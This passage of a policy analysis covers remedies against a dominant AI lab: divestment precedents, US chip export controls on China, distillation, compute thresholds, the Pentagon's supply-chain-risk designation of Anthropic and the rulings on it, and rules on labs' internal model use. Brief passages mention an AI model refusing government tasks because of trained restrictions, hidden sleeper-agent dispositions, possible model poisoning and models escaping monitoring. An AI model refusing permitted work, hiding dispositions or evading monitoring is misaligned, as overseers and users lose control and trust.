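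A court can also order a company to give up shares without causing a fire sale. In its March 2025 filing, the U.S. Department of Justice quoted a 1961 Supreme Court decision on the need for "measures effective to restore competition". In that decision, the Court ordered the chemical company du Pont, which sold paint and fabrics to General Motors, to give up its entire 23% stake in the carmaker. Du Pont distributed the shares to its own shareholders in stages, finishing in 1965, so it didn't have to find buyers for all of them at once.

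A lower court had tried a milder remedy that let du Pont keep its shares but took away most of the votes. The Supreme Court thought this wasn't enough. An investor without votes still has a reason to compete less hard against a company it partly owns. Suppose Google owns 14% of a rival lab and wins a customer from it worth $100 in profit. Google gains $100 but loses $14 on its shares, for a net gain of $86. The effect is modest at 14%, and the lab has just as much reason as before to take customers from Google.

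For a stake that small, limits on the terms of the investment might be better than a ban. A regulator could address most of the FTC staff's concerns by forbidding exclusive cloud contracts, vetoes over the lab's decisions and access to its confidential plans. It would also have to watch the supply of chips, because Anthropic could replace Google's money more easily than the computers Google provides for training.

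A ban on investment is therefore safest while several other companies can afford to fund a lab. If one company had most of the money and chips, its rivals would have nowhere else to get them, and a regulator would have to find those rivals new funding before banning the company's investments.

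## US export controls on AI chips for Chinese companies

Since October 2022, companies have needed an American licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. No government has made a larger attempt to keep companies from getting what they need to build advanced AI, so these controls are the best available test of whether such restrictions work. The test is imperfect because the Chinese buyers aren't monopolists and the US government wants to hold back a rival country rather than protect competition.

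Most of the rules apply to every company headquartered in China. The US government also keeps an Entity List of organisations that face stricter limits. Huawei, which designs China's best-known AI chips, has been on it since 2019, and the AI lab Zhipu since January 2025.

### Why governments control chips

In a 2024 paper cited by Akimitsu, Girish Sastry and colleagues argued that compute is unusually easy to govern because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because few companies produce it. A large data centre uses too much electricity to hide easily. A seller can withhold a chip, but nobody can take back a published training method. Officials can also count chips and compare their speeds.

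Three companies make essentially all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and one company does almost 90% of the advanced packaging that joins memory to processor. Many of these suppliers are outside the United States, where American antitrust law can't reach them. Export controls can reach them because they also cover foreign products made with American technology, including the chips that TSMC makes for Nvidia in Taiwan.

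The main measure in the rules is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

### Four years of changing rules

| Date | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for chips above both a speed limit and a data-transfer limit | Sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 stop; Nvidia makes versions that comply |
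| October 2023 | The government drops the data-transfer limit | Sales of those versions stop; Nvidia makes the slower H20 |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule extends licensing to most of the world | The government never enforces it |
| April 2025 | Licences for the H20 | Sales stop |
| July 2025 | The government says it will license the H20 | Sales can resume |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the faster H200 | Few chips reach China |
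| November 2026 | Licences for data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies | Existing operators have 90 days to get one |

The Biden administration issued the Diffusion Rule in its last week. Eighteen allied countries and territories would have faced few limits, most others could have imported only a capped number of chips, and China would have remained under a near-total ban. The rule also covered the trained parameters of some closed models. After protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule. It didn't formally remove most of the rule until November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

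Meanwhile, the Trump administration twice moved towards allowing chip sales to China. It halted exports of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025 but allowed them again three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In December, President Trump said Nvidia could also sell the H200, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds. The H200's total processing performance (TPP) is almost seven times the H20's.

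Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control agency, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. But in July 2026 he told Congress there had been only "minimal exports" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026).

By then the Chinese government was limiting imports as well. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that China had approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. Their American licences are thought to allow up to 100,000 chips each, but most of those chips must stay outside mainland China.

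The newest rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, also covers chips outside China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes it as aligning remote access with the limits on shipping chips. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Twelve million TPP is the combined power of about 750 H100s. Linked data centres count as one, and the rule also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after it receives the chips. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need licences too, unless the buyer is an American company.

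The Commerce Department delayed the new rule for a year, although Trump had approved action three times, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared a trade dispute with China, and the Treasury and the National Security Council eventually wrote the text.

In early December 2026, the US licensed some chip sales while the strictest limits on renting chips were in force. Selling Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to any buyer with a Chinese parent company still required a licence, wherever the buyer was. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed this in May, though officials disagreed about whether the rules had previously left a gap.

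### The compute gap and the lag in models

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its dataset in March 2025 and China about 15%. The dataset covered only a fraction of the world's AI supercomputers, and Chinese companies have reasons not to disclose theirs, so the true ratio could differ considerably. China couldn't easily close the gap with its own chips. Kessler estimated in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year.

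The gap in models is much smaller. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model in early December, scored 81% on a hacking test, up from its predecessor's 33%, even after Moonshot removed cyberattack material from its training. Export controls haven't kept Chinese labs from developing capabilities that worry governments.

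A simple model shows how a fivefold gap in compute can produce such a short lag. Effective compute is the compute used in training multiplied by improvements in methods. If American and Chinese labs have equally good methods and both increase their effective compute at the same rate, then

lag in years = ln(ratio of compute) ÷ ln(yearly growth in effective compute)

Suppose that each year training compute triples and better methods make it six times as effective, as in Ho and colleagues' estimate. Effective compute then grows 18-fold a year, so a fivefold gap produces a lag of ln 5 ÷ ln 18, or about 0.56 years (just under seven months).

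The close match with Epoch AI's figure is partly luck, since a country's share of compute isn't the same as a lab's training budget. If training compute didn't grow, the same gap would mean a lag of 11 months. In either case, the lag depends on the logarithm of the gap, so with 18-fold growth, halving Chinese labs' compute again would put them only three months further behind.

Three months could still matter, because a leading lab whose research speeds up sharply, as in the example of the two labs, could make enormous progress in that time. Besides limiting the final training run, a chip shortage means a lab can run fewer experiments and has less capacity to serve customers, and benchmark scores don't show either effect.

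### How much of the lag the controls caused

The effect of the controls is hard to measure because nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without them, and several other things have kept Chinese labs behind. OpenAI was already ahead when the controls began, almost two months before it launched ChatGPT. American companies have also had far more money to spend on data centres. And since 2025 China's government has caused some of the chip shortage itself by discouraging or restricting purchases of Nvidia's chips to help domestic manufacturers.

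The best evidence that the controls hurt Chinese companies is their own testimony. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. DeepSeek was then training V3, the cheap model that beat GPT-4, on about 2,000 chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rule. V3's success is weak evidence of what a strict ban would have done, because that rule allowed chips that were nearly as useful as the banned ones.

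The controls probably explain much of the compute gap up to 2025, but a smaller and very uncertain part of the lag in models. They also had the lasting side effect of giving Chinese chipmakers customers who couldn't buy Nvidia's best products, since a company denied one supplier has a strong reason to build up another. James reports that Chinese-made chips now dominate the Chinese market.

### Distillation

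Chinese labs can also make up for missing chips by distilling American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. Their models thereby gain some of the abilities that the American developers used compute to produce. Distillation still requires chips, but fewer than a lab would need to develop the same abilities independently.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. In talks with the United States in July, Chinese officials had already defended it as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to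 train home-grown rivals* (2026).

Sources disagree about how much distillation helps Chinese developers. An American official told Reuters that the US government sees it as the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both sides have an interest in their answer. The American answer, for example, implies that the chip controls would otherwise have worked. Distillation alone can't explain improvements in methods that Chinese labs have published and others have adopted.

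A lab could prevent most distillation by not selling its best models. That would protect its lead but also give it exclusive access to those models. In a domestic market, a regulator worried about monopoly might want to tolerate some distillation because it helps followers keep up.

### A company that already owns its data centres

Export controls cut off Chinese companies while they were still building up their supply of chips. A dominant American company would probably already own a large supply by the time a regulator acted. Epoch AI estimates that Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI compute, though their labs use only part of it.

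Suppose a fictional company, Larkfield, owns a million AI chips and uses 30% of them for research and the rest to serve customers. A regulator then bans it from buying or renting more. If a rival that also starts with a million chips doubles its supply every year, it will have four times as many as Larkfield after two years, so the ban would eventually be a severe handicap.

But Larkfield could immediately drop its customers and move every chip to research, which would more than triple its research compute. Better methods would also let it do more with the same chips each year. The public would lose access to Larkfield's models while the company's researchers got more out of them, the opposite of what the regulator wanted. A regulator that banned Larkfield from buying chips would therefore also need to limit how it uses the ones it has, or order it to sell some.

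A regulator would have an advantage at home because it could send inspectors into data centres, whereas abroad the US government relies heavily on what exporters and their customers report. But American export law deals with foreign access to technology, so Congress would probably have to pass a new law before anyone could stop an American company from buying chips for its own domestic use.

A ban on selling chips to a large American lab would also be harder to keep in place. The US repeatedly loosened its controls on China because Nvidia wanted to sell there and the president wanted a trade deal, even though Chinese labs have no American voters behind them. An American lab's employees, investors and customers would all lobby against a ban, as would the chipmakers.

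### Compute caps, training licences and cloud checks

Several proposals would limit compute without banning purchases. Most are meant to prevent dangerous models, not monopolies, but a regulator could use the same tools against a company that was too far ahead.

A compute cap limits how much computation any single training run can use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes an international ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence.

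A licence is more flexible, because a regulator can approve some large runs and refuse others before the developer pays for them. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licensing developers of the most sophisticated models in 2023. Anthropic's 2026 draft bill would instead let officials block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*.

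In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify foreign customers' identities and report certain large training runs. The November 2026 rule goes further, requiring exporters and data centre operators to rule out control by companies from embargoed countries. Such checks are well suited to customers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent much of their compute, but would do little about Google because it would be checking itself.

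Caps and licences both need a threshold, and the choice of threshold matters a great deal. The table assumes an H100 runs at 40% of its top speed and costs $2 an hour to rent.

| Operations in training | Rental cost | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | $1.4 million | 39 days |
| 10²⁵ | $14 million | About a year |
| 10²⁶ | $140 million | More than ten years |

A cap on training compute at 10²⁴ FLOP would affect anyone with a couple of million dollars to spend, including start-ups and some universities, while a cap at 10²⁶ would affect only a small number of rich companies. The November rule's limit of 750 H100s looks strict by this standard, because a Chinese company renting that many chips couldn't train a 10²⁶ FLOP model in any useful time. However, one company's full allowance of 100,000 H200s could train one in about a month.

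### What Kaplan's figures mean for thresholds

Several American rules have used the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's 2023 order required developers to report training runs above it, the Diffusion Rule used it to determine which models' parameters were controlled, and California used it in its 2025 law on frontier AI.

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published internal data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) showing that this threshold would have missed most of the company's recent models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that many took "considerably less", and that the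 figures include the reinforcement learning that follows initial training.

A licence requirement for runs above 10²⁶ would therefore have let one of the world's leading labs train most of its models without a licence. It might still have covered the best ones. A commenter on backslashN's post notes that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, gave the figure only for most of the year's models, so the largest ones, Fable and Mythos, may have used more.

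Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ FLOPs of training compute, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. McCandlish said the change could affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. David Sacks objected that 10²⁵ is about a hundredth of what leading models use and would burden smaller companies (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026)). Kaplan's figures, published four days later, suggest the gap is often much smaller. But Sacks is right that some small developers would be affected, since a run of that size costs only about $14 million. A law could exempt them by also setting a minimum revenue for coverage.

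The lower threshold wouldn't stay useful for long either. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take less than 10²⁵ in about 15 months. If the compute needed only halves each year, the low end of the published estimates, this will take a little over three years. DeepSeek's V3 was already below the threshold in 2024, at roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations. A regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but each reduction would cover more companies that pose no danger of becoming dominant.

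OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested measuring pretraining loss instead, which shows how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. This accounts for better methods as well as more compute, but not for what the model learns later. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points below it. Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push labs to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own risks. Anthropic would combine tests of the finished model with measures of how well it can escape monitoring and how much AI contributes to building its successors.

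Those tests come after a developer has trained the model, so compute is still useful for deciding in advance whom to watch. Looking at all of a company's research compute may be more useful than looking at single training runs. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that labs log every job on their chips, let auditors check the logs, and reduce the share of compute that goes to making models more capable. In its example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and most of the rest serves customers. Dean and Larsen accept that basic logging isn't robust enough against a company determined to cheat, but they think stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%.

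Tadepalli (2026), in *R&amp;D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives a reason to expect results from such a limit. He argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a lab has good reason to buy more research compute as well, and that this accounts for much of the speed-up METR attributed to AI. He uses a formula much like Cotra's, in which

speed of progress in methods ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

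If research labour stayed the same, Dean and Larsen's cut would slow progress in methods by about 42%. A lab could offset this slowdown with 2.7 times as much research labour. That much labour would be very hard to hire, but perhaps not hard to get from better AI. The limit would therefore have to become tighter as AI systems got better at research.

Unlike a ban on new chips, this would work on a company that already owns its data centres, and Larkfield couldn't escape it by abandoning its customers. But auditors would need continuous access to the company's systems, far more access than customs officers need to stop a shipment of chips.

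## The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) notes that the government usually reserves this label for companies from hostile countries. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick a target and fire without a human decision.

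### How a contract dispute became a ban

Judge Rita Lin's August ruling, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), gives the most detailed account. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users had always prohibited the two disputed uses.

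That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but wanted to keep the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. It thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for the first, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February 2026. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said he had many other suppliers, and gave Anthropic three days to accept. He threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk if it refused, or perhaps to use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Anthropic endangers national security and the second that it is essential to it.

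Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred companies that work with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation, which rested on two laws, on 3 March. On 4 March Emil Michael, the official who had written the risk assessment, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

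### What the designation forbids

Hegseth's and Trump's posts went much further than the two laws:

| Measure | Whom it restricted | What it forbade | Latest ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's post | All federal agencies | Any use of Anthropic's technology, after a phase-out of six months for some | Unlawful |
| Hegseth's post | All companies that do business with the military | Any commercial activity with Anthropic | Unlawful |
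| Designation under Section 3252 | The Pentagon and its contractors | Using Anthropic as a supplier for national security systems | Unlawful |
| Designation under Section 4713 | The Pentagon and its contractors | Contracts with Anthropic, and subcontracts that use it for Pentagon work, where they involve covered information technology | Lawful |

Suppose an aerospace company uses Claude to write targeting software for the Pentagon and booking software for an airline. Hegseth's post would have forced the company to stop using Claude for both or lose its military contracts. The surviving designation affects only the targeting software. That designation lasts until the secretary changes or withdraws it, according to the notice quoted in a court petition by Anthropic (2026).

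The designation may have a wider effect in practice. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A cautious contractor might do so to avoid having to prove that Claude was never used in its military work.

None of these measures limited what Anthropic could do with its own models. It could still train them, use them for research and sell them to most of the economy. AT&T's 1956 decree was nearly the reverse, because it exempted work for the government.

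### The California ruling

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because challenges under Section 4713 must go to the federal appeals court in Washington. In California, Judge Lin suspended the other measures 17 days later. On 27 August she ruled that those measures were illegal retaliation for speech protected by the First Amendment, and that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before they took effect.

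Much of the evidence came from the government's own documents. Michael wrote in his memo that Anthropic's risk level had risen partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Before the dispute became public, nobody at the Pentagon had recorded any concern that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk, and the company had passed an 18-month vetting for top-secret work.

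The government's technical case also changed. Michael had warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. Anthropic presented undisputed evidence that it can't access, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before deploying it. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. But it conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, so its case against Anthropic in particular depended on whether it could trust the company.

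Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) said the government would probably appeal. Meanwhile, the government told the Washington court that Lin's ruling didn't undo the second designation because the two designations were separate actions (MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026)).

### The appeals ruling and the dissent

The Washington court had already refused in April to suspend the Section 4713 designation. According to MeriTalk, the court said Anthropic faced "a relatively contained risk of financial harm", while a suspension would have meant judges managing how the military obtained AI during a war.

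On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that the Pentagon couldn't be sure Claude would "perform as needed and intended". He cited the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users, and a recent dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in an overseas military operation.

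This argument doesn't depend on Anthropic having an off switch. A supplier that shapes a model's behaviour before delivery can affect what the model does months later, even if the supplier can no longer access it.

The majority also rejected the free speech claim. In its view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. The majority thought the process was fair because Anthropic received prompt notice and could contest the decision afterwards.

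Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law's definition of a supply-chain risk didn't cover Anthropic, according to the case summary in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic's lawyer had argued at the hearing that if Claude didn't meet the Pentagon's needs, the Pentagon could simply not buy it.

The wording of the two laws explains part of the split between the courts. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Section 4713 covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system, so it is easier to apply to an American company that openly restricts its product. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary in key parts of its ruling even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

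The wording doesn't explain the disagreement about free speech, because both courts considered the same few weeks of events. Lin's account of the motive is more convincing, at least for the two posts. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", neither of which is a technical fault. He could also have ended the Pentagon's contracts with Anthropic without banning the Pentagon's other contractors from dealing with the company.

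The majority's concern about reliability is still reasonable. People could die if a model refuses an order in combat, and the research on sleeper agents suggests that testing might miss a hidden disposition. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief on the government's side, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but creates uncertainty if it supplies critical technology while keeping control over its lawful military uses.

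But every leading lab trains its models to refuse some requests, so the same reasoning could justify excluding any of them. The trade association CCIA, which supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a risk and leaves contractors less certain of their status.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would agree to a rehearing. Morse bases this prediction on three major cases since 2018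 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive. These cases are encouraging for Anthropic, but they are a small sample.

### How much the government depended on Anthropic

Hegseth had other suppliers, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. But replacing Claude would take time. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that in early March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. The Pentagon would therefore still rely on Anthropic for up to six months, even though it had just called the company a danger to national security.

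The government found it harder to do without Anthropic's newest model, Mythos, which Anthropic offered to selected users in April for defensive cybersecurity. According to news reports cited by Lin, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, soon began deploying it, and senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on it. A government can replace an ordinary model fairly easily when several labs have similar capabilities, but it has much less leverage when only one lab has a capability it badly wants.

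One proposed safeguard is for governments to buy critical AI from several independent suppliers. Suppose an agency gets $2 million of value a day from one lab's model and would need 180 days to replace it. Losing the model would cost $360 million. If a second supplier could take over in ten days, the loss would be $20 million, a saving of $340 million. Keeping that supplier ready for $50 million a year would pay for itself if the yearly chance of losing the model were above roughly 15%. The second supplier might be worth paying for even at a lower risk, because the first lab would have less power to dictate terms.

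The suppliers would have to be independent in practice. Stead and Hobbs point out that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute, so the government might lose access to two labs' models at once if both labs rent from the same cloud company. Agencies would also need to test their systems regularly with the second model, since instructions and software written for one model may work badly with another.

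The designation made this kind of safeguard harder to maintain. The Pentagon excluded one of the three leading labs, and it wanted the same "any lawful use" term in all its AI contracts. Buying from several labs protects a government against any one lab's demands, but it doesn't protect citizens against the government, because if one lab refuses to help with mass surveillance, officials can ask another.

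### Discipline, retaliation and power in the executive

Stead and Hobbs call the dispute "a warning shot" about concentrated power from AI. It could be a warning about labs or about governments. Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, provide a useful way to think about both. They reject the idea that states and AI companies are always competing for power, and distinguish four relationships, each of which appears in this dispute:

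| Relationship | In the dispute |
|---|---|
| A company strengthens the state | Claude supports military and intelligence work |
| The state strengthens a company | Anthropic gets contracts and security clearance; OpenAI later gets a deal |
| A company weakens the state | Hegseth accuses Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations |
| The state weakens a company | The Pentagon excludes Anthropic, and Trump extends the ban to all agencies |

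The last relationship supports the more reassuring lesson that a government can still discipline a leading lab. Several agencies began cutting off Claude on the day of Trump's post, whereas the AT&T lawsuits took years. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the measures. Anthropic estimated that the full restrictions would cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026.

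Anthropic still went public at a very high valuation that year, and its research sped up. Lin suspended the widest measures after a month, so this doesn't show that a full ban would have failed. But even a full ban would have slowed Anthropic's research only indirectly, by reducing its revenue, so a regulator worried about a lab's internal use of AI would need a different power.

The other lesson is that officials who can restrict labs can use that power to punish critics, or to gain more control over AI themselves. Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. The lawyer wouldn't answer yes or no. In a brief to the court, 38 people who work in AI said the measures discouraged open debate about the technology's dangers.

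The two restrictions Anthropic defended would also have limited the executive's power. AI systems that never refuse would remove an obstacle to the kind of coup Forethought warns about. A lab's terms of use can work somewhat like a soldier's right to refuse an unlawful order, although Anthropic wanted to prohibit some uses that might be lawful.

Hegseth replied that "unelected tech executives" shouldn't decide how the military operates. This is a serious objection, since a lab with a veto over military operations would itself hold a lot of political power. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and he had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. A company that declines to sell for certain purposes has much less power than one that can stop an operation, though the difference would shrink if the government had no other supplier.

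Congress would be better suited than Anthropic or Hegseth to decide how far the government may use AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Singh and Reuel's framework obscures this option because it treats the state as a single actor. In this dispute, the president, the Pentagon and the courts wanted different things. A measure that weakens a lab may strengthen the executive without strengthening Congress or the courts.

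Section 3252 already contained safeguards against abuse. The secretary had to determine that no milder measure was reasonably available and tell Congress which alternatives he had considered. Pentagon rules also required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Lin found only boilerplate about milder measures, and Michael wrote the assessment while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic.

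An agency with power over labs would be safer if the officials who buy AI had no part in deciding which labs to restrict, and if labs could go to court before a restriction took effect, except in an emergency. Anthropic could afford to fight in two courts for most of a year, but a smaller lab might have accepted the Pentagon's terms in February.

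## Proposed rules on how labs use and share their own models

While the Pentagon was removing Claude from its systems, Anthropic's own researchers could keep using it as much as they liked. A rule to change that would have to cover internal deployment, either by requiring labs to share their best models or by limiting how their staff use them. Researchers, legislators and the head of Anthropic have proposed rules of both kinds.

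### Why internal use is the hardest access to limit

Most limits on a company work because what it does requires other people to take part. A chipmaker has to ship the chips, an investor has to provide the money, and AT&T would have needed customers for its computers. A lab that uses a new model for its own research needs no outside help. It already has the model and the chips, and its own computers hold the records of what the chips did.

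Outsiders can see only part of how a lab uses its own models. A power company knows how much electricity a data centre uses, and a cloud provider knows how busy its chips are, but neither can easily tell whether the chips are answering customers' questions or helping to design the next model. Employees know, but there may be fewer of them as AI takes over their work. Even METR's evaluators, whom Anthropic had invited in, couldn't publish most of the evidence they found most informative. By late November 2026, Anthropic had delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), but the public couldn't check this independently.

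The fictional Larkfield makes it possible to compare the proposals. Suppose it finishes a model that its nearest rival will need six more months to match, and the model makes Larkfield's research three times as fast. If d is again the number of months for which only Larkfield has the speed-up, then

lead in normal months = 6 + 2d

where a normal month is a month's progress at the old speed. With no rule at all, the rival gets its own speed-up after six months, and by then Larkfield is 18 normal months ahead.

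### A duty to sell whatever the lab uses

On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suggests requiring labs to let anyone buy any model they use internally. She offers this as an alternative to keeping several companies equally advanced at the frontier, which she thinks would be difficult to arrange and would leave each of them less time to work on safety. If Larkfield had to sell its model on the day its researchers started using it, the rival could use it too, so d would be zero and the lead would stay at six normal months.

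Cotra proposes that a third party check whether labs comply. The verifier would need a list of every model running on a lab's chips to compare with the models the lab sells. Congress would have to create both the verifier and a duty to share, since American courts seldom make a company share with its rivals.

Larkfield could follow the rule and still keep most of its advantage. It might charge the rival fifty times what it costs to run the model, or sell so little capacity that the rival could run only ten AI researchers while Larkfield ran ten thousand. It could also forbid customers from using the model to build competing ones, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do. So the law would also have to regulate price, capacity and contract terms, much as the 1982 AT&T decree did for telephone connections.

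Another gap is the definition of a model in use. Labs produce many unfinished versions during training. Researchers might use one version for a week and then replace it with a better one, and the lab might never offer either for sale. A law could cover every version that does useful work, but it would have to exempt safety testing so that labs didn't have to sell models before knowing whether they were dangerous.

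### Claude Mythos Preview and the danger of selling to everyone

In April 2026 Anthropic thought its model Claude Mythos Preview was too dangerous to sell to everyone. It said the model was a leap forward in hacking ability, and offered it only to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. These organisations were to use it to secure their own software.

Under a strict version of Cotra's rule, Anthropic would have had to sell Mythos to anyone who could pay, including criminals, or stop using it. The case for restricting it was that attackers and defenders can both use the same skill to find software flaws. A hospital's software supplier that finds a flaw first can fix it before anyone uses it to break in.

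Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published in June, supports some of this. It found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but it was less clear that Mythos was much better at finding them in practice. Selling Mythos openly may therefore have been less dangerous than Anthropic's announcement suggested. The danger was also temporary, since other labs would probably reach the same level within months.

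On 9 June Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The restriction had lasted about two months, so a regulator might have an option between immediate sale and permanent secrecy. It could let a lab delay a sale while the lab built safeguards, provided that independent defenders got access in the meantime.

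A delay would still help Larkfield if its researchers had the model during those two months, because its lead would grow from six normal months to ten. If the same rule kept the model from Larkfield's capabilities researchers until it went on sale, the lead would stay at six. A lab would then have a reason to finish its safeguards quickly.

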